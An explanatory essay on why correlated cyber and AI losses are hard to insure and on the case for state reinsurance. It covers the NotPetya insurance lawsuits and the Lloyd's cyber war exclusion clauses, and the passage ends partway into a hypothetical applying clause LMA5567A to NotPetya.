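# Insuring correlated cyber and AI catastrophe, and the case for state reinsurance

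## Why correlated losses are hard to insure, and what a state backstop does

Cyber insurance pays firms for losses from hacking, data theft and computer system failures. For an ordinary loss, such as an attack that shuts down one company's network for a week, it works much like fire insurance. But insurers exclude or cap coverage for events that would hit thousands of customers at once, such as the failure of a large cloud provider or malware that spreads through a widely used program. Many are now excluding losses from artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Several governments already back private insurers against other disasters, such as terrorism and floods, and there are proposals to do the same for cyber attacks and AI. Whether that is wise depends on how insurers pool risk and what happens to the pool when many losses occur at once.

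### How an insurer works

The policyholder pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to cover certain losses up to a maximum, the limit of the policy. Premiums across all the insurer's policies (its book) have to cover expected claims, running costs and a return to investors. The insurer needs investors because claims sometimes exceed premiums, and it then has to draw on its capital, the money shareholders have put in or the firm has kept from earlier profits. If the capital runs out, claims go unpaid, so regulators and rating agencies want insurers to hold enough for a very bad year. They describe such a year by its return period, the average time between losses of at least a given size. A 1-in-100-year loss has a 1% chance of occurring in any one year.

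Insurers also buy insurance themselves, from reinsurers. Reinsurers took in about $220 billion in premiums in 2015, according to *The benefit of global diversification*, a guide from Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers. Some reinsurance contracts split premiums and claims in fixed shares. In the other common form, excess-of-loss reinsurance, the insurer keeps losses up to a set amount, called its retention, and the reinsurer pays the next layer. *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1999) gives the example of a reinsurer that pays the part of a loss between $500,000 and $2 million.

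Reinsurance lets a Florida insurer swap some hurricane risk for Californian earthquake risk, but it cannot supply more capital than the world's insurers and reinsurers hold in total. The Harvard economists Cutler and Zeckhauser use "cataclysm" only for an event that strains the whole industry's reserves, and conclude that reinsurers are by definition poor at covering one.

### The conditions of insurability

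In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner drew up eight criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six. Losses should be accidental, largely independent of one another, and bounded in size. The insurer should be able to estimate how likely and how large they are. Both sides must be able to agree on a premium. The policyholder should not cause the loss on purpose, or grow careless because of the cover.

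Car accidents come close to meeting all six, since they are thousands of separate events. American motor insurers could spread the losses across their own policies, so in the mid-1990s they passed less than a tenth of their premiums to outside reinsurers, by Cutler and Zeckhauser's figures. Insurers call frequent, mostly separate losses like these attritional. A tail loss is rare and far larger than the annual average.

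A cyber event that spreads through shared technology makes nearly every condition on the list harder to meet. The policyholders' losses are not independent, because they have one cause. They are hard to estimate because few such events have occurred and, as Lopez and Nkameni (2026) point out in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, data on cyber losses are scarce in general. The requirement that losses be accidental is also an awkward fit when an attacker chooses the target and the moment. An insurer can always compute its largest possible loss by adding up its policy limits, but there is no natural boundary well below that sum. A hurricane damages only the houses in its path, whereas a flaw in widely used software can affect policyholders around the world.

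AI adds a version of the same problem. Many firms now build their products on a small number of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that a few companies train. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that most of the difficult cases are old problems in a new form, but that this concentration is a new problem because a fault in one model could produce claims against many insurers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whose remarks to the Financial Times they quote, thought insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at a single customer but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

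### What correlation does to a pool

Correlated losses are losses that tend to strike many policyholders in the same event, because they share a cause. The damage they do to a pool follows from a short formula. Let σ² be the variance of the yearly loss on one policy, n the number of policies, and ρ the correlation between the losses on any two of them. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances, each σ², and n(n−1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

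σ² [(1−ρ)/n + ρ]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the insurer adds policies, but the second does not depend on n. If ρ is zero, the insurer can make the average loss as predictable as it likes by selling enough policies. When ρ is above zero, adding policies cannot reduce the uncertainty in the average loss below a fixed level.

If an insurer holds 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, its expected total loss is $100 million. Correlation between the losses doesn't change that expected total, but it does change how far the actual total is likely to fall from it.

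| Policies | Correlation ρ | Expected total | Standard deviation | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | $100 million | $10 million | 10% |
| 20,000 | 0 | $200 million | $14 million | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | $100 million | $223 million | 222.7% |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | $200 million | $445 million | 222.6% |

If losses are independent, doubling the number of policies in a large portfolio cuts the spread of total losses, relative to expected losses, by almost a third. The spread barely falls if the losses have a correlation of even 0.05.

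Even a correlation of 0.05 can produce a year of very large losses. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 each policyholder has a 0.78% chance of a loss, and that in the remaining year a shared failure raises the chance to about 23%. The insurer then pays roughly $78 million in an ordinary year and $2.3 billion in the bad one. The average annual payout is still $100 million, and the correlation is still 0.05. The insurer has a better than four-in-five chance of going twenty years without a bad year, and its accounts for that period would give it good reason to think it was overcharging.

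Accumulation risk is the danger that one event produces claims on a large part of an insurer's book. Lopez and Nkameni include it in their model of cloud failure by separating two regimes. In the standard regime, interruptions hit policyholders one at a time and pooling works. In the stressed regime, a cloud provider fails, and all its customers have claims for the same outage. The model implies that underwriters should keep the book balanced among cloud providers, much as property insurers avoid covering too many houses on one coast. The number of providers in the market limits how much this helps. If three providers shared the book equally, the failure of one would still bring claims from a third of it.

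As an insurer sells more policies against independent risks, the capital it needs per policy falls towards zero, but if the risks are correlated, it still needs some capital per policy however many it sells. Jaffee restates this result, which comes from the insurance economist David Cummins, in a *Commentary* that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published in 2006.

### Heavy tails and the nondiversification trap

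The standard deviation understates the risk when a single event can cause an enormous loss. A loss has a heavy (or fat) tail if its probability falls only slowly as its size grows. For example, according to Resources' *Are Catastrophes Insurable?*, damage from a 1-in-20-year event is then much worse, not just somewhat worse, than damage from a 1-in-10-year event.

In a common model, the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−α) for x above 1, so a smaller tail index α means a heavier tail. If an insurer that holds risk A replaces half of it with half of an independent risk B with the same distribution, its portfolio becomes (A+B)/2. When this portfolio's loss exceeds a very high x, it is almost always because one of the two risks exceeds 2x by itself. The chance of that is about 2 × (2x)^(−α), which is 2^(1−α) times the chance for A alone. Diversifying therefore halves the chance of an extreme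 loss when α is 2, leaves it about the same when α is 1, and raises it by about 40% when α is 0.5.

Jaffee thought this might explain why insurers so often decline catastrophe risk altogether. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) later proved that, for a class of losses so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite, anyone who prefers less risk to more should hold one such risk rather than a mixture. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) extends this "diversification penalty" to several models in which the losses depend on one another.

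Every real policy has a limit, so its expected loss is finite. When losses are bounded, pooling eventually reduces an insurer's risk, though possibly only once the pool is larger than one insurer can assemble. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) describes the trap this can create. In its model, the industry as a whole has enough capacity to share a catastrophic risk fully through reinsurance. But an insurer that starts sharing on its own takes on other firms' disasters before the pool is large enough for averaging to help, so it may do better to stay out. If every insurer stays out, nobody offers the cover. The trap requires both heavy-tailed losses and limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put in. Ibragimov and colleagues see a possible role for a central agency in bringing enough insurers in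 together.

There have been too few large events to estimate α for cyber risk, so it is uncertain how far this applies there, but the correlation problem exists either way.

### The cost of capital that waits

In the earlier example, the insurer with 10,000 policies needs about $2.2 billion on top of its premiums to survive the year in which 23% of its customers claim. If investors want 5% a year more than they would get from safe bonds, that capital costs $110 million a year, which is more than the expected claims. The price of a policy then rises from $10,000 to $21,000, even before the insurer pays salaries. Many customers will refuse to pay twice the expected loss, so the risk fails the condition of an acceptable premium.

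Actual markups can be much larger. In the 1990s the California Earthquake Authority, which the state had set up to sell earthquake cover, wanted reinsurance for the layer of its losses between $7 billion and $8.5 billion. It estimated a 1.2% chance each year of losses reaching that layer, for an expected annual cost of $18 million. Cutler and Zeckhauser report that Warren Buffett's company sold the cover for $161 million a year, about nine times as much. *The market for catastrophe risk*, a study of transactions in this market, finds more generally that insurers buy little reinsurance against the largest events, where theory suggests they need it most, and that prices are high relative to expected losses. The most likely of the eight explanations it examines is a restricted supply of capital.

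Insurers have trouble building up a reserve in good years to cover a catastrophe. Cutler and Zeckhauser calculated that to prepare for a loss ten times an ordinary year's claims, an insurer would have to charge an extra 50% every year for twenty years. If the disaster came in year seven, it would have about a third of the money. *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* (Jaffee and Russell, 1997) attributes missing catastrophe insurance more to the failure to arrange such capital than to the textbook causes. Reimer's synopsis of the article gives three institutional reasons for this failure. American accounting rules did not let an insurer earmark a surplus for a future catastrophe, the tax authorities treated money it set aside as ordinary profit, and holding a lot of cash made it a takeover target for buyers who wanted to use the money for something else.

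Insurance managers may also have personal reasons to avoid catastrophe risk. Jaffee quotes the head of the insurer Allstate, who said in 2005 that his industry exists for "things that happen with great frequency and don't cost that much", and that rare, expensive ones are the federal government's responsibility. Jaffee suspected a conflict of interest, because bankrupting an insurer would end its manager's career, while shareholders who invest in many companies can easily absorb the loss of one.

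Jaffee and Russell (2005), in *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?*, doubted that these risks are uninsurable. A flood that causes $50 billion of damage once a century has an expected cost of $500 million a year, and American property insurers then had about $400 billion of capacity. Insurers had sold cover for floods, earthquakes, hurricanes and terrorism, often cheaply, until a disaster struck, and then withdrew it, which looked to Jaffee and Russell like panic. Their objection is a serious one, but the $400 billion also backed every car, house and factory policy in the country, and no insurer could commit the industry's capital to one risk. The history they describe does show that private cover tends to disappear just after an event, when customers most want it and insurers' capital is at its lowest.

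### What a state can do, and the layers of a backstop

A government can raise money after a disaster, whereas an insurer must have it beforehand. A government can borrow quickly and on a scale that no insurer can match, then repay over decades out of taxes or levies, so that people who were not customers in the year of the disaster share the cost. *The Role of Government Contracts in Discretionary Reinsurance Markets for Natural Disasters* bases its case for federal reinsurance on this capacity to spread losses over time. A government can also prevent adverse selection by making contributions compulsory. When cover is optional, the firms most at risk are the keenest to buy, so the price rises and safer firms leave.

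A state backstop is a government promise, made before the event, to pay part of insured losses above a set level. It is easiest to picture as a tower of layers, like the one that D. E. Shaw (2012), an investment firm, drew for a Florida insurer. The insurer kept the first $50 million of loss from any one hurricane, and a fund created by the state legislature provided the next layer.

A state backstop for cyber losses might divide them into layers. The policyholder pays a deductible, and the insurer pays claims above that up to its retention, part of which it may reinsure privately. The state pays only if a trigger is met, which might be the industry's total losses reaching a set amount or an official certifying the event. The state then covers most of each dollar above the retention, and the insurer pays the rest as coinsurance, which gives it some reason to hold claims down. There may also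 be a cap, beyond which neither pays. After the event, the state may recover its money through surcharges on policyholders, a process called recoupment.

Under such a tower, with a retention of $300 million and a state share of 80%, the insurer in the $2.3 billion year pays the first $300 million and a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, or $700 million in all. The state pays the other $1.6 billion. If the state chose to recoup this over ten years, surcharges would need to raise $160 million a year before interest. The insurer needs only $600 million of capital beyond its premiums, so at the same 5%, its yearly cost of capital falls from $110 million to $30 million.

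The state's share has an expected cost of $16 million a year, 1% of $1.6 billion. The government could charge the insurer that full amount, and the insurer would still be about $80 million a year better off, because the charge only replaces claims it no longer expects to pay and it keeps the saving on capital. A backstop can therefore help without being free, because the insurer's problem is raising a large sum when a catastrophe happens. Taxpayers do take on risk, and Buffett's price suggests that private investors would want far more than the expected cost to bear it. Cutler and Zeckhauser suggested that the government sell a small slice of its exposure, perhaps 1%, to private investors and use the price they ask to set its own.

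A free backstop also drives out or deters private reinsurers and investors, who cannot compete with a price of zero. *Financing Losses from Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a working paper from the US Congressional Budget Office, warned that several kinds of government policy were reducing the private capital available for catastrophes. One source of such capital is the catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs. Jaffee and Russell preferred that the state only lend to insurers at market rates after a disaster, as a central bank lends to banks in a panic, and leave the insuring to them. They conceded that insurers might still refuse to offer the cover.

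### Moral hazard at three levels

Moral hazard means that people have less reason to prevent a loss when someone else will pay for it. With a state backstop, policyholders may spend less on security, insurers may choose and supervise their customers less carefully, and people may come to expect the government to rescue everybody, whatever the contracts cover.

A firm faces a 2% chance each year of a $10 million cyber loss, an expected cost of $200,000 a year. For $60,000 a year it can buy security that halves the chance. If the firm is uninsured and looks only at average costs, it buys the security, because spending $60,000 cuts its expected losses by $100,000.

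Suppose the firm now has insurance that pays 90% of the loss, at a premium that is the same for careful and careless firms. The firm bears only 10% of the loss, so the security saves it $10,000 a year and costs $60,000, and it stops buying the security. The insurer's expected claims are then $90,000 a year higher than if the firm had kept it, and the insurer must recover this from its customers as a group.

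A risk-based premium, which falls when the customer takes measures that lower the expected loss, restores the firm's incentive to buy security. The security cuts the insurer's expected payment from $180,000 to $90,000. If the insurer passes on the full saving, the firm saves $90,000 in premium and $10,000 on its own share of the expected loss, so the security is worth buying again. Any discount above $50,000 would be enough. But the insurer has to be able to tell which customers have the security and whether it works, and checking costs money.

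Whether the insurer will do this depends on how much of the loss it would bear. Suppose the loss would occur only in an event large enough to trigger a backstop, and the state would then pay 80% of the insurer's claim without charge. The customer's security now saves the insurer $18,000 a year instead of $90,000. The insurer can't offer a larger discount than that without losing money, so the firm gains at most $28,000, including the $10,000 saved on its own share of the loss, from a measure that costs $60,000. A free backstop can therefore undo the incentive created by a risk-based premium without changing the customer's contract. The full incentive would return if the state charged the insurer for the backstop and reduced that charge by the missing $72,000 when the customer was better protected.

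Governments have often charged premiums that are flat or otherwise poorly matched to risk. Cutler and Zeckhauser describe the American agency that insures company pensions, which used to charge $19 per member plus $9 for every $1,000 of unfunded benefits, up to a maximum of $53. A plan reached that maximum once it was short by about $3,800 per member, and its sponsor could then let the shortfall grow without paying a higher premium.

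Expecting a government rescue makes even uninsured firms less careful. If the firm in the example believes that the government would cover half of its loss in a national emergency, the security is worth only $50,000 to the firm, less than it costs. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma, after a 1972 paper by James Buchanan. Announcing that there will be no help doesn't solve the problem if nobody believes it. The Minneapolis Fed's *Flaws in the ointment* describes an example that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used in 1977. Banning building on a floodplain may be good policy, but the ban works only if the government also refuses to bail out people who build there anyway and are flooded.

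Few governments could refuse to cover losses after an attack that stopped hospitals or payments. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments are therefore already insurers, without a contract or a premium, and that a formal scheme may reduce moral hazard compared with this implicit one. Cutler and Zeckhauser make a similar case for collecting at least some money beforehand. The argument is sound only if the price responds to what the insured does. Trout cites the American scheme for nuclear accidents as a case where it did not. The government set each plant's fee by its maximum power output, so no safety measure could lower the fee once an operator had chosen the reactor's size.

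## The NotPetya lawsuits: Merck and Mondelez against their insurers

In June 2017 attackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, malware that reached at least 64 countries and halted work at some of the world's largest companies. It caused correlated losses, which insurers struggle to pool. Two of its largest victims, the American drug company Merck and Mondelez, which makes Oreos, claimed on ordinary property insurance and went to court when their insurers refused to pay. The insurers relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts by governments, a type of clause that goes back to eighteenth-century marine insurance.

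### How NotPetya spread and what it cost

Companies doing business in Ukraine used the program, M.E.Doc, to send invoices and tax data to the government. By mid-April 2017 attackers had broken into its maker's systems and could add their own code to the updates, according to an internal Merck report cited in the New Jersey Appellate Division's judgment in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). Merck's server in Ukraine checked for updates automatically, so it received the altered versions. On June 27 NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines in Merck's worldwide network within ninety seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end.

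NotPetya spread so fast partly because of a flaw in Microsoft's software that a leak of US National Security Agency tools had made public, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2018) explains. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but NotPetya could also take passwords from an infected machine's memory and use them to log in to other machines, including patched ones. A multinational with one office in Ukraine could therefore lose computers around the world. The malware encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Victims paid thousands of dollars within hours, but researchers found that the data could not be recovered.

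Merck put its losses from NotPetya at $1.4 billion, and Mondelez claimed $100 million from its insurer. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and ports closed around the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), which also cites an estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Latham & Watkins' *War Exclusion Developments in Cyber Insurance Policies* (2023) puts insurance claims from the attack at about $3 billion.

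On February 15, 2018, the British government blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and the White House did the same a few hours later. Canada and Australia also blamed Russia that month (Garrie and Rosen, 2019). Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian systems had suffered too. The victims included Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks.

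### Merck's policies and the exclusion

Merck held 26 "all risks" property policies for the year that began on June 1, 2017, less than four weeks before the attack. An all-risks policy covers damage from any cause that it does not exclude. Together the policies would pay up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. More than thirty insurers and reinsurers shared this coverage, which was divided into three layers.

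Merck's policies defined physical damage to include "any destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data, coding, program or software", and covered income that Merck lost when its equipment failed because of a malicious act directed at the company. The NotPetya losses were therefore covered unless one of twenty exclusions applied. The insurers invoked the exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, military forces, or an agent of either.

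Merck reported its loss in July 2017. The insurers first cited this exclusion in March 2018, a month after the British and American announcements. Merck sued on August 2, and most of the insurers formally denied the claim later that month. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Merck did not accept this conclusion, but the courts never had to rule on it.

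### Two rulings and a settlement

Judge Thomas Walsh of the New Jersey Superior Court ruled for Merck on December 6, 2021, in a decision that became public the following month (Dyson, 2022). He granted summary judgment, deciding the question without a trial because it depended on the meaning of the contract. He wrote that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything remotely like these facts. The wording had hardly changed in years, although both sides knew that cyber attacks, including attacks by states, had become more common. Because the insurers could have rewritten the clause but had not, he concluded that Merck "had every right to anticipate" that it applied only to traditional warfare.

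Most of the insurers settled with Merck before or during the appeal. The remaining eight disputed $699 million, just under 40% of Merck's total cover. They conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya and relied on "hostile" in its broadest dictionary sense of adverse or unfriendly. On their reading, the policies excluded any damage from a government act that reflected ill will. The insurers' national trade association supported them, while groups representing manufacturers, hospitals and policyholders supported Merck.

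The appeal judges ruled for Merck on May 1, 2023. In New Jersey, as in many places, an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and if a phrase has two reasonable meanings, they choose the one that favors the policyholder. The usual justification is that the insurer wrote the contract and could have written it more clearly. The judges held that this exclusion's plain meaning required military action, so they did not need to call it ambiguous. They held that it did not apply to an attack on a civilian company supplying accounting software to civilian customers, even if a government was responsible.

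They also looked at how courts had treated similar clauses, and found that these had applied only where there was a war or concerted military action:

| Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A passenger died when a German submarine sank the *Lusitania* in 1915 | War exclusion applied |
| A parachute flare from a military operation drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it | War exclusion applied |
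| Vietnam veterans sued a maker of the herbicide Agent Orange | War exclusion applied |
| Two merchant ships in a wartime convoy collided through bad navigation | Not a war loss |
| Hijackers destroyed a Pan Am airliner | War exclusion did not apply |

The judges compared NotPetya to the convoy collision. The ships had sailed together only because of the war, but faulty navigation on a commercial voyage caused the collision. They wrote that NotPetya likewise was not linked closely enough to a military action or objective.

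The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal. On January 3, 2024, shortly before oral argument, three insurers told the court that the argument would not go ahead, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The case settled on confidential terms, which left the 2023 ruling in place. New Jersey's trial courts have to follow that ruling, but courts elsewhere are free to disagree.

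### Mondelez and Zurich

Mondelez sued Zurich American in an Illinois state court in October 2018, after NotPetya crippled thousands of its servers and computers. Like Merck, it had claimed on a property policy. According to SC Media, the policy covered physical damage to data and software, including damage from "the malicious introduction of machine code or instruction". Zurich relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike action that was nearly identical to the one in Merck's policies.

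One difference in wording might have mattered. Zurich's exclusion, as reproduced in Masters (2022), applied to loss caused "directly or indirectly" by a hostile act, whatever other causes contributed. Merck's applied only to loss "caused by" such an act. The broader wording would not have helped Zurich if "hostile" simply means military. But it would have made the comparison with the convoy less persuasive, because a distant link to a military operation might have been enough to exclude the loss.

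Mondelez and Zurich settled on October 27, 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to close, before a jury could decide the case (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). The case produced no ruling on the exclusion, although it is sometimes mentioned with Merck's as a defeat for insurers. Neither side disclosed what Zurich paid.

### The case for the insurers

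The text of the clause gives the insurers a reasonable argument. It refers to hostile action "in time of peace", so it cannot require a war. It also lists governments separately from armed forces, which suggests that a government can take hostile action without using its military. The appeal judges themselves cited the rule that courts should give effect to every part of a policy, yet "hostile" adds little to "warlike" if it means military. The law firm Kennedys, in *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, objects that the outcome depends on an arbitrary distinction between physical and cyber warfare. Other critics, quoted in Insurance Journal (2022), complained that the trial judge had relied on cases that predate the internet.

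The facts may have favored the insurers more than the judgment suggests. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, and more than 10,000 people had died in eastern Ukraine by the time of the attack. Britain blamed the Russian military, and the White House called NotPetya part of an effort to destabilize Ukraine. If the two governments were right, Merck looks much like the milk plant near Saigon, a bystander hit by accident. The weakest step in the appeal judges' reasoning is that they described the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective" without examining the conflict in Ukraine.

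The insurers' reading, though, went much further than the facts required. If any unfriendly act by a government counts, the exclusion removes cover when a foreign agent sabotages a single factory, yet leaves the insurer fully exposed to a criminal gang whose malware does as much damage as NotPetya. Insurers have good reason to exclude war, because it can damage many policyholders at once and nobody can calculate a premium for it. But a clause that depends on who carried out an attack is a poor way to limit accumulation risk.

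The insurers' failure to update the clause is also hard to excuse. Variants of "hostile or warlike action" had appeared in war exclusions since the 1950s. Merck's policies contained a separate exclusion for computers that misread dates, so the insurers knew how to write a clause for a specific kind of computer failure. A group of insurance law professors told the appeal court that clauses excluding or limiting cyber losses had been readily available.

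### Silent cover in property policies

Both disputes became standard examples of silent cover, meaning cover that may exist because a policy neither grants nor excludes it. The label is slightly misleading, because Merck's property policies expressly covered cyber losses, according to its lawyers (Covington, 2023), and Mondelez's policy named malicious code. But neither company's policy wording addressed an attack by a foreign state through a computer network.

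An insurer that counts only its dedicated cyber policies when it estimates its largest possible cyber loss will miss any cyber cover in its property policies. The rating agency Moody's warned of this kind of exposure after the trial ruling.

In 2019 Britain's insurance regulator told insurers to have plans for reducing unintended cyber cover. Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many insurers sell specialist policies, then began requiring every class of policy either to include cyber losses or to exclude them. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) reports that the rush to comply left policies with inconsistent wording, and that insurers outside Lloyd's can still issue policies that don't mention cyber losses. Insurers now face the same question of whether to explicitly include or exclude AI losses.

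Neither lawsuit involved a dedicated cyber policy, which sets out its cyber cover explicitly, with its own limits and usually its own war exclusion. The Merck rulings are therefore relevant to cyber policies only to the extent that the wording is similar.

### What the courts have not decided

The New Jersey courts ruled for Merck regardless of who was responsible for NotPetya, so they did not say how an insurer should prove that a state was behind an attack. A court might accept a government's public statement, or it might demand the intelligence supporting that statement. Garrie and Rosen considered it almost impossible to attribute a cyber attack with complete certainty.

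The appeal judges also declined to say which cyber attacks the old exclusion would apply to. They required a clear connection to war or, at least, to a military action or objective. Malware that an army used to disable air defenses during an invasion would probably meet that test. It is much less clear whether the exclusion would still apply if the malware then spread to a drug company on another continent.

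Since March 2023 Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies to explicitly exclude certain state-backed attacks. Policyholders can no longer argue that such an exclusion fails to mention cyber attacks, but the insurer still has to show that the attack meets its conditions. Simmons & Simmons called the cyber wordings "largely untested" in March 2026. Two months later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, told the US Treasury that there was no settled case law on what counts as cyber war in insurance. There appears to be no court decision from 2025 or 2026 on a war exclusion written for cyber.

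In the closest recent ruling, a ransomware case, a federal judge in Texas held in February 2026 that an unclear clause did not cap what HSB Specialty Insurance owed under a policy's cyber extortion cover, according to Insurance Business' *Court blocks HSB's ransomware sub-limit in first-of-its-kind cyber ruling*. This suggests that courts will require insurers to draft clearly in dedicated cyber policies too. A more direct test could come from an attack on the medical device maker Stryker, described in Araullo's (2026) *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries*. Handala, a group with links to Iran, claimed in March 2026 to have wiped more than 200,000 of the company's systems, and it demanded no ransom.

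The New Jersey reasoning may also matter more for cyber policies than the new Lloyd's clauses suggest. According to Simmons & Simmons, many cyber policies outside Lloyd's still have war exclusions identical or close to a standard wording from before the Second World War. A policyholder with such an exclusion could use most of Merck's arguments unchanged.

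## Lloyd's exclusions for state-backed cyber attacks

The insurers at Lloyd's of London are syndicates, which are pools of investors' capital run by firms called managing agents. A central corporation sets the market's rules. All members pay into a fund that backs the syndicates, so if one syndicate takes on more risk than it can pay for, the others may share the cost. Lloyd's produced its first cyber policy in 1999, and cyber made up 6% of its premiums in 2022, according to its briefing for advisers to the US Treasury, *Cyber Underwriting* (2022).

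Lloyd's already required almost every policy to exclude war. But its underwriters were using more than 40 different war clauses, and the most common one dated from 1938. The NotPetya disputes had shown how poorly such wording fits a cyber attack. In August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Lloyd's issued Market Bulletin Y5381. From March 2023, every standalone cyber policy in the market had to exclude certain attacks by states or by people working for them. At a minimum, the exclusion has to:

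1. remove losses from war, declared or not, unless the policy has a separate war exclusion;
2. remove losses from state-backed cyber attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities;
3. make clear whether this also applies to computer systems outside the impaired state;
4. give the two sides a robust basis for agreeing on attribution, the finding of who carried out the attack and whether a state stood behind it;
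5. define all key terms clearly.

Lloyd's left the exact wording to the insurers and allowed them to ask for exemptions.

### The model clauses

Insurers could start from four existing model clauses, numbered LMA5564 to LMA5567. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, had published them in November 2021 with its bulletin *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* (2021). Few insurers adopted them at first. Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* (2022) reported in May 2022 that the industry was still arguing about the wording. The LMA issued revised versions in January 2023, shortly before the Lloyd's deadline.

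All four clauses exclude war, and cyber operations that are part of a war. In the revised versions, a cyber operation means that a state uses a computer, or directs or controls someone else's use of one, to disrupt other computers or to copy, alter or destroy data. The clauses differ in how they treat state attacks outside a war:

| Clause | Attack that seriously harms a state | Any other state-backed attack |
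|---|---|---|
| LMA5564 | Excluded | Excluded |
| LMA5565 | Excluded | Covered up to a special limit |
| LMA5566 | Excluded | Covered |
| LMA5567 | Excluded, except for computers outside the harmed state | Covered |

The insurer has to write the special limit into LMA5565. If it leaves the space blank, *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (2023), one of the revised versions, provides no cover for these other attacks.

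The LMA defines an "impacted state" as a country where a cyber operation has a "major detrimental impact" on security or defence, or on the country's functioning because an essential service such as finance, health care or utilities breaks down. This is the LMA's version of the "significant" impairment in the Lloyd's bulletin, and neither document sets a threshold in people, days or dollars. Simmons & Simmons point out that preventing a country from functioning is a high threshold, and that it is unclear how long the impairment must last or whether the exclusion still applies if the state recovers quickly.

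Most attacks on companies probably fall well short of triggering the exclusion in LMA5567. In August 2026 American prosecutors charged 17 members of an Iranian group with breaking into 144 US universities, at least 42 companies and five government agencies, many of them on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Even this campaign would probably not trigger the exclusion, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*. Attacks on utilities are harder to judge. Snape (2026), in *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate*, describes attacks that summer on water systems in at least seven American states. Water is an essential service, but several utilities switched to manual operation and officials said that drinking water stayed safe, so it would be hard to argue that the United States had stopped functioning properly. If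 the same attacks had left several cities without water for a week, an insurer would have had a much stronger case for applying the exclusion.

### Who decides attribution

Under the 2021 clauses, attribution depended mainly on whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located blamed another state. Until it did, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference of responsibility, and the original *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* provided that "no loss shall be paid" during this period. If the government took unreasonably long or stayed silent, the insurer had to prove attribution with other evidence. The law firm Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) criticized this approach because that government might itself be the attacker.

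The LMA dropped the payment freeze in 2023. Each clause now comes in two versions. In the A version, both sides consider any available "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include a government's statement, and the insurer still has to prove that the exclusion applies. The B version has no attribution provision, and an insurer that uses it must explain to Lloyd's how it expects to handle attribution.

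The revision also removed an exclusion, found in three of the 2021 clauses, for retaliatory cyber operations among China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States if at least two of them became impacted states. LMA5567's exception for computers outside an impacted state did not apply to these operations, so a Brazilian company could have lost its cover because of a cyber conflict between the United States and Russia.

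*War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), a rival wording from Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, resembles LMA5567A in most respects, including the exception for computers outside the impacted state. But it gives weight to attribution by the government of the impacted state, wherever the policyholder's computers are. If that government has not attributed the attack, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference from the evidence it has. The LMA's revised wording has no such provision, so Munich Re's is more favorable to the insurer. The same clause requires the insurer to supply proof if the government takes too long, but it leaves unclear when a reasonable inference stops being enough.

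### NotPetya under LMA5567A

Suppose that in June 2017 NotPetya had wiped a drug company's computers at its New Jersey headquarters and its Kyiv office, and that the company's cyber policy had contained LMA5567A, the LMA's revised *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*.

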